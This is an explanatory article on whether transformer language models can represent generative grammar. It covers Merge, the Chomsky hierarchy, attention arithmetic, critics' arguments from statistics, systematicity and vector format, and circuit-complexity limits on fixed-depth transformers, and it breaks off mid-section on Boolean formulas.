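# Can Transformers Represent Generative Grammar? The Debate over Language Models and Chomskyan Syntax

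## What are generative grammar and a transformer?

Generative grammar is an approach to linguistics that Noam Chomsky founded in the 1950s. It describes a language with an explicit system of rules or operations that generates the language's sentences and their structures. A transformer is a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and it underlies nearly all of today's large language models. Linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether such a network, which learns from strings of words, can represent the kind of grammar Chomsky has in mind. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what "represent" means.

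### Rules that refer to structure

No language has a longest sentence, because putting "I said that" in front of any sentence makes a longer one. Since memory is finite, a speaker's knowledge cannot be a list of sentences and must instead be some finite means of building them. *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (Chomsky, 1965) defines a generative grammar as a system of rules that explicitly assigns each sentence a structural description, an account of how its words group into phrases and how the phrases nest.

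One of the small grammars in that book generates "sincerity may frighten the boy". Its rules rewrite one symbol as others. A sentence (S) becomes a noun phrase, an auxiliary and a verb phrase, a verb phrase becomes a verb and a noun phrase, and a noun phrase becomes either a determiner and a noun or a noun alone. Further rules insert the words. Applying all these rules from S downwards produces both the sentence and its grouping, [sincerity] [may] [frighten [the boy]]. Chomsky pointed out that the same rules also generate "boy may frighten the sincerity", so a serious grammar needs more.

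Generative linguists hold that the rules of syntax refer to this grouping and never to word order itself. The usual example is the English yes/no question. "The man is happy" becomes "Is the man happy?", and a learner who had heard only sentences this short could explain the change with either of two rules. A word-order rule would move the first "is" to the front, while a structural rule would move the "is" of the main clause.

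"The man who is tall is happy" separates them. Going from left to right, the first "is" comes after "who", and the word-order rule therefore produces "Is the man who tall is happy?", which English speakers reject. The structural rule needs the grouping before it can apply:

[the man [who is tall]] [is] [happy]

Here "the man who is tall" is one phrase, the subject. The "is" inside it belongs to the relative clause, and the "is" after it belongs to the main clause. Moving the main clause's "is" to the front gives the correct question, "Is the man who is tall happy?" A rule that moves the last "is" instead of the first also fails, because it would turn "The man is happy that she is here" into "Is the man is happy that she here?" A rule that counts words fails too, because a subject can be any length.

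Children seem to get this right early. Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, elicited yes/no questions from thirty children aged three to five. The children made errors, which a second experiment examined, but Crain and Nakayama concluded that the children never considered a rule based only on the sequence of words. Three-year-olds have already heard a great deal of English, so the result does not by itself show where the preference for structure-dependent rules comes from. Generative linguists attribute it to the innate language faculty. Separate experiments are needed to test whether a neural network trained on text acquires the same preference.

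### Merge

Early generative grammars contained many rules of different kinds. The Minimalist Program, which Chomsky began in the 1990s, tries to reduce them to a single operation called Merge. Chomsky, Seely and colleagues (2023), in *Merge and the Strong Minimalist Thesis*, describe it as applying to a workspace, the collection of words and phrases available at a given stage. Merge selects two objects from the workspace and puts them in a set, and the set replaces them. "I see the child" takes three applications:

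1. The workspace begins as [the, see, I, child].
2. Merging "the" and "child" gives [see, I, {the, child}].
3. Merging "see" with that set gives [I, {see, {the, child}}].
4. Merging "I" with the result gives [{I, {see, {the, child}}}].

The output of one application can be the input to the next, and nothing limits how often this happens. One operation and a finite vocabulary thus suffice for infinitely many structures. (A full analysis of the sentence would include further elements, such as one for tense.)

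In each of these steps the two objects sat side by side in the workspace, which makes them cases of External Merge. In Internal Merge, one of the two objects is already part of the other. Chomsky and colleagues illustrate it with "The apple was eaten". External Merge builds {the, apple}, then {eaten, {the, apple}}, then {was, {eaten, {the, apple}}}. Now Merge takes {the, apple} from inside this last object and combines it with the whole:

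{{the, apple}, {was, {eaten, {the, apple}}}}

The phrase "the apple" occurs twice. Speakers pronounce only the higher occurrence, at the beginning of the sentence. The lower one remains next to "eaten", so listeners understand the apple as the thing eaten, not the eater. Linguists traditionally called this movement. They analyze "What did the child see?" in a similar way, since "what" stands at the front but is the object of "see". The link between a displaced phrase like this and the empty position where listeners interpret it is called a filler-gap dependency.

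A set has no order, so {the, child} and {child, the} are the same set. On this theory, word order arises only in externalisation, the step that turns a structure into speech or sign. Chomsky and colleagues use this to explain the question rule, arguing that an operation on sets cannot refer to the first "is" because a set has no first element. The explanation assumes that the question rule applies before externalisation, which the English data alone do not establish.

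Merge is simple to state, but linguists have not settled which conditions restrict it. Marcolli, Chomsky and Berwick (2023), in *Mathematical Structure of Syntactic Merge*, gave it an exact algebraic form, which later attempts to relate Merge to attention use. Chesi (2024), a generative linguist himself, finds in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?* that minimalists leave the restrictions on Merge underspecified and that their solutions to different problems often rest on conflicting premises. There is therefore no agreed generative grammar of English to check a network against.

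### Strings, structures and the Chomsky hierarchy

Two grammars can generate the same strings but assign them different structures. For example, one grammar might treat "the third yellow house" as a flat group of four words, while another nests it as {the, {third, {yellow, house}}}. Suppose the houses on a street are white, yellow, yellow, white and yellow, in that order. If "third" and "yellow" each modified "house" independently, as the flat grouping permits, the phrase could refer to the third house, which is also yellow. But it refers to the fifth house, the third of the yellow ones, and only the nested structure predicts this. Chomsky and colleagues use the phrase as evidence that Merge combines exactly two objects at a time.

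The set of strings that a grammar generates is its weak generative capacity, and the set of structures it assigns to them is its strong generative capacity. Chomsky thought the study of weak capacity "of rather marginal linguistic interest", except when a type of grammar cannot generate even the right strings. Mathematicians and computer scientists have still worked mostly on strings, because they can prove things about them, and most theorems about transformers also concern strings.

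The standard scale for weak capacity is the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks types of grammar by the form of their rules. Each class in the table contains the ones above it. The computer scientist Aravind Joshi proposed the mildly context-sensitive class later, in 1985.

| Class | Rules | A pattern it adds | Memory that suffices to recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular (finite-state) | A symbol becomes a word, or a word followed by one symbol | ab, abab, ababab ... | A fixed amount |
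| Context-free | A symbol becomes any sequence, whatever surrounds it | aⁿbⁿ: some a's, then equally many b's | A stack |
| Mildly context-sensitive | Several systems, among them tree-adjoining grammar | aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ | For tree-adjoining grammar, a stack of stacks |
| Context-sensitive | A symbol becomes a sequence in a stated context | a repeated 1, 2, 4, 8 ... times | Space proportional to the input |
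| Recursively enumerable | Any rewriting rule | The computer programs that eventually halt | Unlimited |

English is not a regular language. "The cat died", "the cat the dog chased died" and "the cat the dog the man owned chased died" each pair n nouns with n verbs, with the last noun going with the first verb. A device with a fixed amount of memory cannot keep track of the count once n is large enough. A context-free grammar can handle any n, because the rule "S becomes a S b" adds a matching pair around whatever is already there. A stack can also match the pairs, because the last item stored is the first one removed.

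Whether any natural language goes beyond context-free strings stayed open much longer than linguists believed. Chomsky wrote in 1965 that Paul Postal had shown it, but Gerald Gazdar and Geoffrey Pullum argued in 1982 that every published proof, including Postal's argument from Mohawk, was faulty. Shieber (1985), in *Evidence Against the Context-Freeness of Natural Language*, then supplied a sound one from Swiss German. In Swiss German subordinate clauses all the noun phrases can come before all the verbs:

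mer em Hans es huus hälfed aastriiche (we / Hans, dative / the house, accusative / helped / paint: "we helped Hans paint the house")

"Hans" goes with "helped" and "the house" with "paint", so the links cross instead of nesting. Dutch has crossing links too, but Dutch nouns do not show case. As Kallmeyer and Bladier (2018) explain in *Parsing Beyond CFG*, the crossing is therefore not visible in the string, which is roughly k nouns followed by k verbs, a context-free pattern. Case makes the crossing visible in Swiss German, where the verb for "help" requires a dative object and the verb for "let" an accusative one, and speakers reject the sentence if a noun has the wrong case.

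The proof considers only Swiss German sentences that fit a fixed template: "Jan says that we", any number of accusative phrases ("the children"), any number of dative ones ("Hans"), some fixed words, any number of verbs meaning "let", any number meaning "help", and the final verb "paint". The template is a regular language, and the sentences of a context-free language that fit a regular template always form a context-free language. In the Swiss German sentences that fit, the number of "let" verbs must equal the number of accusative phrases, and the number of "help" verbs must equal the number of dative ones. Writing one letter for each kind of phrase gives aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ, which is not context-free. (A stack would have the b's on top of the a's when the a's were needed to match the c's.) Swiss German is therefore not context-free. Its other word orders don't affect the proof because the template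 excludes them.

Shieber took his data from four native speakers of the Zürich dialect, who judged 62 clauses in shuffled order and agreed on nearly all of them. He admitted that this was not a controlled experiment, but his argument relies only on which strings speakers accept, not on any claim about meaning or phrase structure. He also noted that such cases are hard to find, which is why natural language is usually placed a little above context-free, in the mildly context-sensitive class. This class allows limited crossing dependencies, and a computer can still parse its languages in reasonable time.

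### Knowledge and use

Few people can follow "the cat the dog the man owned chased died" at first hearing, and nobody produces a sentence with a hundred levels of embedding. One could object to Shieber that real clauses never go beyond, say, five levels, and that any language with such a limit is context-free. He answered that the same reasoning would make every natural language regular, and even finite.

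Chomsky made competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, the subject of linguistic theory, and distinguished it from performance, the use of that knowledge under limits of memory and attention. A generative grammar specifies which structures go with which sentences but leaves open how anyone computes them in real time, and Chomsky insisted that it is not a model of a speaker or hearer. Chesi objects that linguists sometimes use the distinction to deflect criticism, since minimalists themselves appeal to computational efficiency, which concerns steps of computation. The distinction matters for the comparison with neural networks because a transformer is a procedure that runs on actual strings. Its errors on deep embedding might reflect missing knowledge or limited resources, and people who disagree about transformers often disagree about which explanation is right.

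### How a transformer works

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, with one part that encodes the source sentence and another that writes the translation. Most of today's language models keep only the second part. At each position in a text, they compute how probable every possible next piece of text is.

A transformer first splits text by a fixed procedure into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The original English–German system had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. For each token, the network looks up a vector, a list of numbers adjusted during training (512 numbers in that system). Since the computation that follows would otherwise ignore word order, Vaswani and colleagues added to each vector a second one that encodes the token's position using sine and cosine waves of different frequencies.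 Learned position vectors worked about equally well. The transformer's input therefore encodes word order, which Merge leaves out, but not phrases.

Attention is the step in which each token's vector takes in information from other tokens. The network multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another's key (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up) gives a score for how much the other token should contribute. Dividing by the square root of d, the length of the query and key vectors, keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax function then raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which makes the results positive weights that add up to one. The new vector is the average of the values under these weights. For all tokens at once:

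Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values row by row.

As an example, we can compute the output at "sleeps" in the three words "the child sleeps". The numbers are invented and much smaller than real ones. The query of "sleeps" is (2, 0, 1, 0), so d is 4 and its square root is 2.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
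| the | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 0) |
| child | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (0, 1) |
| sleeps | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

The weights are e⁰ = 1, e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, each divided by their sum, 11.11. The output is 0.09 × (1, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 1) + 0.24 × (1, 1), or about (0.33, 0.91). Most of it comes from "child". The numbers in this example were chosen so that the weight of 0.67 would suggest the relation between a verb and its subject, but the formula does not require a trained network to weight words by their grammatical relations.

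In a language model, each token may draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The network enforces this by setting the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. At "child" in the example, only "the" and "child" would have nonzero weight.

Each layer runs several attention computations in parallel, each with its own three matrices; Vaswani and colleagues used eight. These are called attention heads and are unrelated to the head of a phrase in syntax, such as the verb in a verb phrase. The network joins the heads' outputs and adds the result to the token's existing vector. A small feedforward network then processes each position separately, and its output is also added to the vector. The next layer repeats these steps on the resulting vectors. The original model had six layers, and later ones have 12 to 96 or more, according to *Speech and Language Processing*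 (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025).

Attention connects any two positions in one step, whereas in earlier recurrent networks the number of steps grew with the distance between them. This helps with a sentence like Jurafsky and Martin's "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", in which "are" has to agree with "keys" and not with the nearer "cabinet". But the number of layers is the same for every input, so a sentence with twenty levels of embedding gets no more layers than a sentence with one. Much of the theory of what transformers can compute starts from this restriction.

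After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at each position by another matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training then changes all the matrices slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Basic training consists only of repeating this process over a very large amount of text, and the network never receives syntactic trees or brackets. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For "the child sleeps", this is the probability of "the", times that of "child" after "the", times that of "sleeps" after "the child".

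### Five senses of "represent a grammar"

Someone who asks whether such a network can represent a generative grammar may be asking any of five things.

(a) Does it accept the right strings? This is a question about weak generative capacity. Chesi calls the general task of generating and recognising all and only the sentences of a language the Language Problem. A language model assigns probabilities to strings instead of classifying them as grammatical or ungrammatical, and every string gets some probability because a softmax over finite scores never gives exactly zero. Researchers therefore have to add a convention, for example that the model should give the grammatical member of a minimal pair ("the keys to the cabinet are" against "the keys to the cabinet is") the higher probability.

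(b) The question of strong capacity is whether the network computes the right structures. For example, it would have to distinguish the nested grouping of "the third yellow house" from the flat one. Its vectors are not labeled, so an investigator must first define which pattern of numbers counts as a tree.

(c) Does it build the structures by an operation like Merge? It could get the structures right without one, as standard parsing programs do when they recover trees by filling in a table of possible phrases. Chomsky also holds that the internal language is a body of knowledge, not a process, and so has no algorithm, so people dispute what it would mean for a running program to share an operation with it.

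(d) Does it learn all this from text? An engineer can set a transformer's matrices by hand so that it recognises a particular language, but training might never arrive at those settings. It might instead arrive at settings that give the same answers on common sentences but wrong answers on rare ones.

(e) Does it do this as humans do? A network could satisfy (a) to (d) after training on far more words than any child hears, or while making errors unlike those humans make. It might also learn languages that no child could, which matters to Chomsky and colleagues because they require a theory of the language faculty to allow every possible human language and exclude the impossible ones.

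Positive results rarely carry over from one of these to another. A transformer that classifies every string correctly may still assign the wrong structures, and building a transformer by hand doesn't show that training would produce one like it. Negative results can carry over. If no transformer with a fixed number of layers could accept exactly the strings in a certain set, then no amount of training text would enable one to do so. Nor could any such transformer compute the right structures for those strings, assuming that this includes detecting strings that have no structure.

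## Why do critics say that transformers cannot represent syntax?

To show that transformers cannot represent syntax, and not just that existing ones fail to, a critic must identify a limitation that more training could not remove. Critics have based their arguments on the statistics of word strings, the human ability to recombine words, and the way a transformer stores information. Only the storage argument starts from the transformer's design. The recombination argument dates from 1988 and concerns neural networks in general, and the argument from word statistics is thirty years older.

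### Word statistics

Chomsky (1957), in *Syntactic Structures*, compared two strings:

Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

"Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and its reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", are both nonsense, but English speakers recognise only the first as grammatical. They read it with the intonation of a normal sentence and remember it easily, but they read the reverse like a list of unrelated words, with falling intonation on each.

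Chomsky used the pair against a particular kind of statistical model, which he had described a year earlier in *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956). The model takes a sample of English, records how often each word follows each sequence of n words, and generates text with those frequencies. Engineers now call this an n-gram model. The argument runs:

1. Probably no pair of neighbouring words in either string had ever occurred in English.
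2. A statistical model therefore rules out both strings as equally remote from English.
3. Speakers accept one string as grammatical and reject the other.
4. So a statistical model of this kind cannot explain what speakers know.

Chomsky argued that longer sequences do not help because they are rarer. As the sequences get longer, the model excludes more and more grammatical sentences as improbable but still admits a great many ungrammatical strings.

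The weak step is the claim that the model must treat the two strings alike. As Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, pointed out, this follows only if the model gives zero probability to whatever its sample lacks. Statisticians avoid that by smoothing, which reserves some probability for unseen events, and one such method had appeared in 1953. Pereira built a small model in which each word predicts one of 16 hidden classes and the class predicts the next word:

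p(next word | previous word) = Σ p(next word | class) × p(class | previous word), summed over the classes

The model groups words into classes that it isn't given in advance, so it can learn what sort of word tends to follow "green" without having seen "green ideas". After training on newspaper text, it assigned Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" a probability about 200,000 times that of the same words in reverse order.

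Some generative linguists concede that even simple statistical models can prefer a grammatical string to an ungrammatical one. In *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018) report that a model conditioned on only the two previous words prefers the grammatical string by a factor of about 38. They then compared the coverage of string models with that of syntactic theories. They tested one such model and a recurrent neural network on 150 contrasts from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, 105 sets of contrasts from a textbook, and all 120 orders of the five words in Chomsky's sentence. The models explained 13 to 31 percent of the fine gradations in people's ratings, which grammars that only classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical do not try to explain. But the models lost 43 to 49 percent in coverage when separating grammatical from ungrammatical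 sentences, and 12 to 35 percent on the controlled contrasts. Neither model was a transformer, so these results are weak evidence about current systems.

Chomsky was more cautious in 1957 than many who cite him. In a footnote, he wrote that once a language's grammar is given, it can be useful to study the language's use statistically. He also did not rule out a more elaborate relation between statistics and syntax, though he said every proposal he knew of had obvious flaws.

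The same book also argues, without appeal to frequencies, that English is not a finite-state language. English can nest pairs such as "if" and "then" or "either" and "or", as in "if either it rains or it snows, then ...", much as it nests nouns and verbs in "the cat the dog chased died". With m nested choices of two options each, 2ᵐ combinations need different endings, so Chomsky concluded that a device producing sentences from left to right needs at least 2ᵐ internal states. This rules out n-gram models of any length because their memory is fixed, not because they use statistics. A transformer can attend to every earlier word in its input, so the proof does not apply to it as it stands.

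### Strings and hierarchy

Later critics moved from word frequencies to the claim that syntax ignores word order altogether. *Structures, Not Strings* (Everaert, Huybregts, Chomsky and colleagues, 2015) uses words like "anybody", which need a negative. English speakers accept "The book I bought did not appeal to anybody" and reject "The book I bought appealed to anybody". The negative does not have to come earlier in the sentence, since in Japanese the one that *nani-mo* ("anything") needs comes after it, on the verb. Coming earlier is not enough either. English speakers also reject "The book I did not buy appealed to anybody", where "not" comes before "anybody" but is inside the relative clause.

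Everaert and colleagues contrast this view with approaches that treat sentences as strings, such as the machine translation of the time, which matched strings in two languages by statistical likelihood. Their examples show what a model of English has to be sensitive to, but not that a model trained on strings cannot learn this. The paper was also published two years before the transformer was introduced.

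Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large language models are not about natural language* that a language model "in its current probabilistic form" can never be a model of human language. They describe language models as probabilistic models that analyse "flattened" strings of words, and trace them back to 1913, when the mathematician Andrey Markov counted how vowels and consonants alternate in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. They see human language, by contrast, as a system inside the mind that recursively generates hierarchical structures, which determine meaning.

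They wrote this as a commentary on an article by Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, a cognitive scientist and a linguist who think language models are useful to linguistics. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that many critics share one pattern of reasoning, which they call the String Statistics Strawman:

1. Language is a formal system that generates sentences from structural representations.
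2. Language models, like Markov's, are statistical models trained on the surface statistics of strings.
3. Chomsky showed in 1957 that such statistics do not suffice to characterise language.
4. Therefore language models do not model language as a generative system.

Defenders of the models call the critics' objection a strawman because it fits an n-gram model and not the models in question. They argue that everything Bolhuis and colleagues say about the two systems could be true and the conclusion could still be false, since people learn language from sound and nobody infers from this that they can represent only patterns of sound.

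A probabilistic context-free grammar, which is an ordinary context-free grammar with a probability attached to each rule, shows most directly that a grammar can be both probabilistic and hierarchical. In Chomsky's small grammar for "sincerity may frighten the boy", suppose, with invented numbers, that a noun phrase becomes a determiner and a noun with probability 0.6 and a noun alone with probability 0.4, that "sincerity" and "boy" are equally probable nouns, and that every other rule has probability 1. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of the rules that build it. The subject contributes 0.4 × 0.5 and the object 0.6 × 0.5, so the sentence has a probability of 0.06.

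The same grammar can predict the sentence one word at a time, as a language model does. "Sincerity" comes first with probability 0.2. "May" and "frighten" must follow, then "the" comes next with probability 0.6 and "boy" with probability 0.5. The product is again 0.06. So a system that outputs only next-word probabilities can still compute them from trees.

Recursive grammars can have probabilities too. If "S becomes a S b" and "S becomes a b" each have probability 0.5, then the string of n a's and n b's has probability 0.5ⁿ, for every n ≥ 1. These rules form a statistical model of a pattern that no finite-state device can generate. Futrell and Mahowald add that probabilities can be assigned to Minimalist Grammars, a formal version of the theory that uses Merge.

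So a model can be probabilistic and still represent hierarchical structure. Training on strings does not rule out such structure in principle either, because programs can infer hidden hierarchical structure from strings, a task known as grammar induction. These replies do not show whether transformers in particular do so. Futrell and Mahowald think that current ones do, but they treat this as an empirical question and grant that the parses inside the models can be wrong.

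The critics' best response is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, that children do not learn from strings alone either, since they bring an innate language faculty to what they hear. But this shifts the question from what a network can represent to which generalisations it tends to learn, and that depends on training and inductive bias.

Most of the commentary's other objections also concern learning. Bolhuis and colleagues object that models need enormous amounts of text, go through none of the stages that children do, and learn impossible languages as readily as possible ones. They also compare the roughly 20 watts that a brain uses with the 70 megawatts that one data centre needs for 100,000 processors. These would be reasons to doubt that models learn or work as people do, but they have no bearing on whether models can represent syntax, since a machine could use millions of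 times as much power as a brain and still compute the same syntactic trees. Their claim that language models form no structures that determine meaning is relevant to representation, but the commentary offers no evidence from inside a trained model.

### Recombining words

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued against connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind by networks of simple connected units. Their argument is based on what they call systematicity. Anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann", and a theory of the mind ought to explain why.

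Fodor and Pylyshyn favour what they call the Classical explanation, in which complex thoughts contain simpler ones as parts and mental processes respond to this structure. Their example is inferring "A" from "A and B". A Classical machine writes the expression A&B on a tape, and whenever something of the form P&Q appears, it writes P. The rule works for any P and Q because the expression for P is literally part of the expression for P&Q. In their connectionist machine, one node stands for A&B, another stands for A, and activity spreads along a connection between them. The node for A&B has no parts, although its label does, and its connection to A would not enable the machine to infer C from C&D.

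McLaughlin (2009) presents the resulting challenge as a dilemma in *Systematicity redux*. If connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it is not an adequate theory of the mind's architecture. If it explains systematicity by implementing a system of structured symbols, it is not an alternative to the Classical theory.

Neither side of the dilemma entails that a network cannot represent a grammar. Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that a network "can perfectly well implement a Classical architecture". A transformer that built syntactic trees and operated on them would be such an implementation, and a generative linguist could fairly count it as a success for generative grammar. The argument is about whether networks offer a rival explanation of the mind, so people who cite it to show that transformers cannot handle syntax are misapplying it.

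Correct behaviour alone would not answer the challenge, though. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) imagine a language with just four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A network could store all four in a list and use them without error. But a list of three would be just as easy to store, so the list does not explain why every speaker of the language knows all four, whereas an analysis into two names and a relation does.

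One objection is that symbols do not guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's version. A Turing machine that composes its representations from "John", "Mary", "Jane", "loves", "hates" and "fears" may be able to represent "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that a symbol system can be designed with such gaps. They reply that the gaps require an extra rule, such as one that lets only certain names come first, and that symbol systems are systematic by default.

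If the difference is only in what each system does by default, the design of the particular network matters. Unlike a machine with one node per thought, a transformer looks up the same vector for "Ann" wherever the name occurs and, within each layer, applies the same matrices at every position. This makes it natural for the network to treat "Ann" as the same item in both sentences, although the design does not force its later layers to do so.

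Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni claimed in *Nature* in 2023 that a transformer had met the challenge. They trained it on many small artificial languages in which some words stood for coloured discs and others for operations, such as repeating the previous disc three times. For each language, the network was given a few examples and then had to interpret a new combination. Goodale and Mascarenhas took the version that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic and tested it on new combinations from the same test grammar. They tried 100 strings, each with every possible pairing of words and colours. The network was right on all pairings for 51 strings, on some for 24 and on none for 25. On one string very similar to another that it had mastered, it gave the intended answer 46 percent of the time, and only 16 percent when the word it had to generalise to meant yellow. It could learn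 from examples a word for repeating a disc two to eight times, the range it had met in training, but not a word for repeating it once or nine times.

One would not expect people to fail in these ways, but Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on the same strings. The failures also depended on the training data. When the researchers left operations with an output of length four out of that data, the network could no longer reliably learn a fourfold repetition from examples. The results therefore apply to one network and one training regime, and do not establish what transformers can represent. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that networks still lag behind people in recombining familiar parts, but by less than ever before, and notes that people also depart from the symbolic ideal.

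### The format of a transformer's vectors

The philosopher Colin Klein does argue from the architecture. Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, asks in what format a system holds its information. A plain set imposes no order on its members, so he calls it sublinear. A list is linear, and anything with more structure than a list, like a tree or a graph, is supralinear. (The sets that Merge builds are nested inside one another and so amount to trees.) He then argues:

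1. Human language processing requires supralinear formats.
2. The vectors that a transformer passes from layer to layer can have at most a linear format.
3. So transformers do not process language as people do. What they model is the body of text they learned from.

He takes the claim about humans from cognitive science, including Chomsky's work from the 1950s. The claim about transformers rests on two facts about their design.

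One reason is that a transformer's basic operations ignore the order in which it stores its vectors. Attention only adds up weighted values, so storing the words of "the child sleeps" in another order would just reorder the outputs in the same way. For a transformer T without masking, Klein writes this as T(PX) = P T(X), where X is the input and P shuffles its rows. Word order makes a difference only because the network adds a position vector to each token.

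The other fact is that masking keeps a token from drawing on later ones, so adding words to the end of a text doesn't change the vectors for the earlier words in any layer. Klein illustrates this with "To fish, you need a rod", in which "fish" is a verb, and "To fish, you are a giant", in which it is a noun. Only the later words reveal which it is, but a masked transformer has the same vector for "fish" in both cases. Klein infers that such a transformer cannot bind later words into earlier structure, as building a tree would require.

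Storage without order is not much of an obstacle to representing syntax, because a program can represent a tree as an unordered collection of statements such as "word 2 is the subject of word 3". Klein mentions a software package that builds graphs out of a data type he classes as sublinear. He accepts that a richer format can be built on a poorer one, so his argument rests mainly on masking.

But systems that build trees can also have the property that masking produces. A parser that reads from left to right and keeps unfinished phrases on a stack builds trees, yet after "to fish" the contents of its stack cannot depend on words it has not read. The same is true of a human listener. Klein notes elsewhere in the paper that the sequence of states of any automaton has this property, and his definition of automata includes those with unlimited memory. The property therefore cannot distinguish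 linear from hierarchical processing.

Nor does the vector for "fish" have to change for the network to represent the right tree. Every link between two words joins an earlier word to a later one, and the vector of the later word can record it. In "the child sleeps", "child" could record its link to "the", and "sleeps" its link to "child". The analysis of "fish" as a noun could likewise sit at "are" or "giant". Klein concedes that his argument is not "entirely knockdown" and that some such scheme is possible. His remaining objection is that later positions would have to carry information about the whole tree so far, and he sees no obvious mechanism for this. That is a question about how much structure vectors can hold and what a fixed number of layers can compute with it, which calls for constructions and theorems. (The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had proposed a way to encode constituent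 structure in vectors in the 1980s.)

Klein also suggests what transformers might be doing instead. An automaton that could produce the training text would pass through a series of states, and a transformer might compute those states in parallel. His simplest example is a machine that enters state A whenever it reads 0 and state B whenever it reads 1. The machine takes n steps to read n symbols, but a parallel device can replace every symbol with its state at once. Klein justifies using finite-state automata by pointing out that a transformer handles only texts of limited length. A finite-state automaton can indeed produce any set of strings with a maximum length. But that includes the sentences any person will ever hear, so the existence of such an automaton is no evidence that a transformer lacks syntactic trees. Klein calls this part of the paper speculative. He archived the paper in August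 2025 as a draft he was "not entirely happy with", while standing by its general argument.

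## Which grammars can a transformer compute in principle?

Klein's argument leaves open how much structure a fixed number of layers can compute. Theorists study this, mostly for weak generative capacity, by asking what a transformer could do if someone chose its matrices by hand. Most complexity theorists believe a conjecture implying that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot recognise every context-free language, or even every regular one. This limit does not apply if the amount of computation can grow with the length of the input.

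### What counts as recognising a language

In this research, a language is a set of strings, and a network recognises it by accepting every string in the set and rejecting all others. In *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026), the network reads the string and an end marker, and a classifier accepts or rejects the string based on the last layer's vector at the end marker. The same network, with the same matrices, has to be right for strings of every length. If length were limited, the question would be trivial, because a large enough network could store any finite list of strings.

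No physical computer handles strings of every length, so theorists have to idealise, and which grammars a transformer can compute depends on how they do it. One choice is precision, the number of bits in each number inside the network. Telling N positions apart takes log₂ N bits, which is about 10 bits for a thousand positions and 20 for a million, so theorists often let precision grow in proportion to log N. With fixed precision, no number in the network can hold a count that keeps growing. Unlimited precision is unrealistic because it lets a single number hold the whole input, however long, which no real machine could do.

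The type of attention also affects what a transformer can compute. Softmax gives every token some weight, which makes proofs awkward, so theorists often replace it with hard attention, in which only the highest-scoring token contributes. When several tokens tie, averaging hard attention takes the mean of their values, which allows the network to count. If every token gets the same score, and each "a" has the value 1 and every other symbol the value 0, the mean is the share of a's in the string. A network that picks just one of the tied tokens cannot count in this way.

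The third choice is whether the depth is fixed, as in ordinary language models, or may grow with the input.

### The limit on a fixed number of layers

Theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which pass zeros and ones through a network of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which is also the number of steps it needs when gates work in parallel. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1, so it can count.

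William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a fixed-depth transformer with log N precision computes nothing outside TC0. In outline:

1. Attention over N tokens needs about N² dot products, and a circuit can compute them all side by side.
2. Multiplying numbers of this precision, adding up N of them, and dividing for the softmax each take a threshold circuit whose depth does not depend on N.
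3. The feedforward network handles each position separately, with a fixed number of operations.
4. One layer therefore costs a fixed depth, and a fixed number of layers costs a fixed multiple of it.

NC1 allows more steps in sequence than TC0 because the depth of its circuits may grow in proportion to log N, though each gate takes at most two inputs. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, but most complexity theorists believe that some problems in NC1 are outside TC0 because they need a depth that grows. If the theorists are right, no fixed-depth transformer can solve those problems, however wide it is or however long it trains.

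### Why formulas are harder than brackets

A fixed-depth transformer can match nested brackets by counting, although this is the textbook example of a task that needs a stack. Each opening bracket counts as +1 and each closing bracket as −1. By attending equally to every token up to its own position, a token can obtain the running total, which is the current depth of nesting. In "( [ ] )" the totals are 1, 2, 1, 0. The "]" takes the total from 2 to 1, so its partner is the latest earlier bracket that raised the total to 2. That bracket is "[", which is the same kind, so the two match. In "( [ ) ]" the ")" also takes the total from 2 to 1, but its partner is "[", so the network rejects the string.

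The procedure takes a fixed number of layers for any depth of nesting, as long as the transformer's numbers are precise enough to store the count. Jerad and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that log-precision transformers can recognise well-nested brackets of any number of kinds.

The hard case is a formula made of true (T) and false (F), joined by "and" (∧) and "or" (∨):

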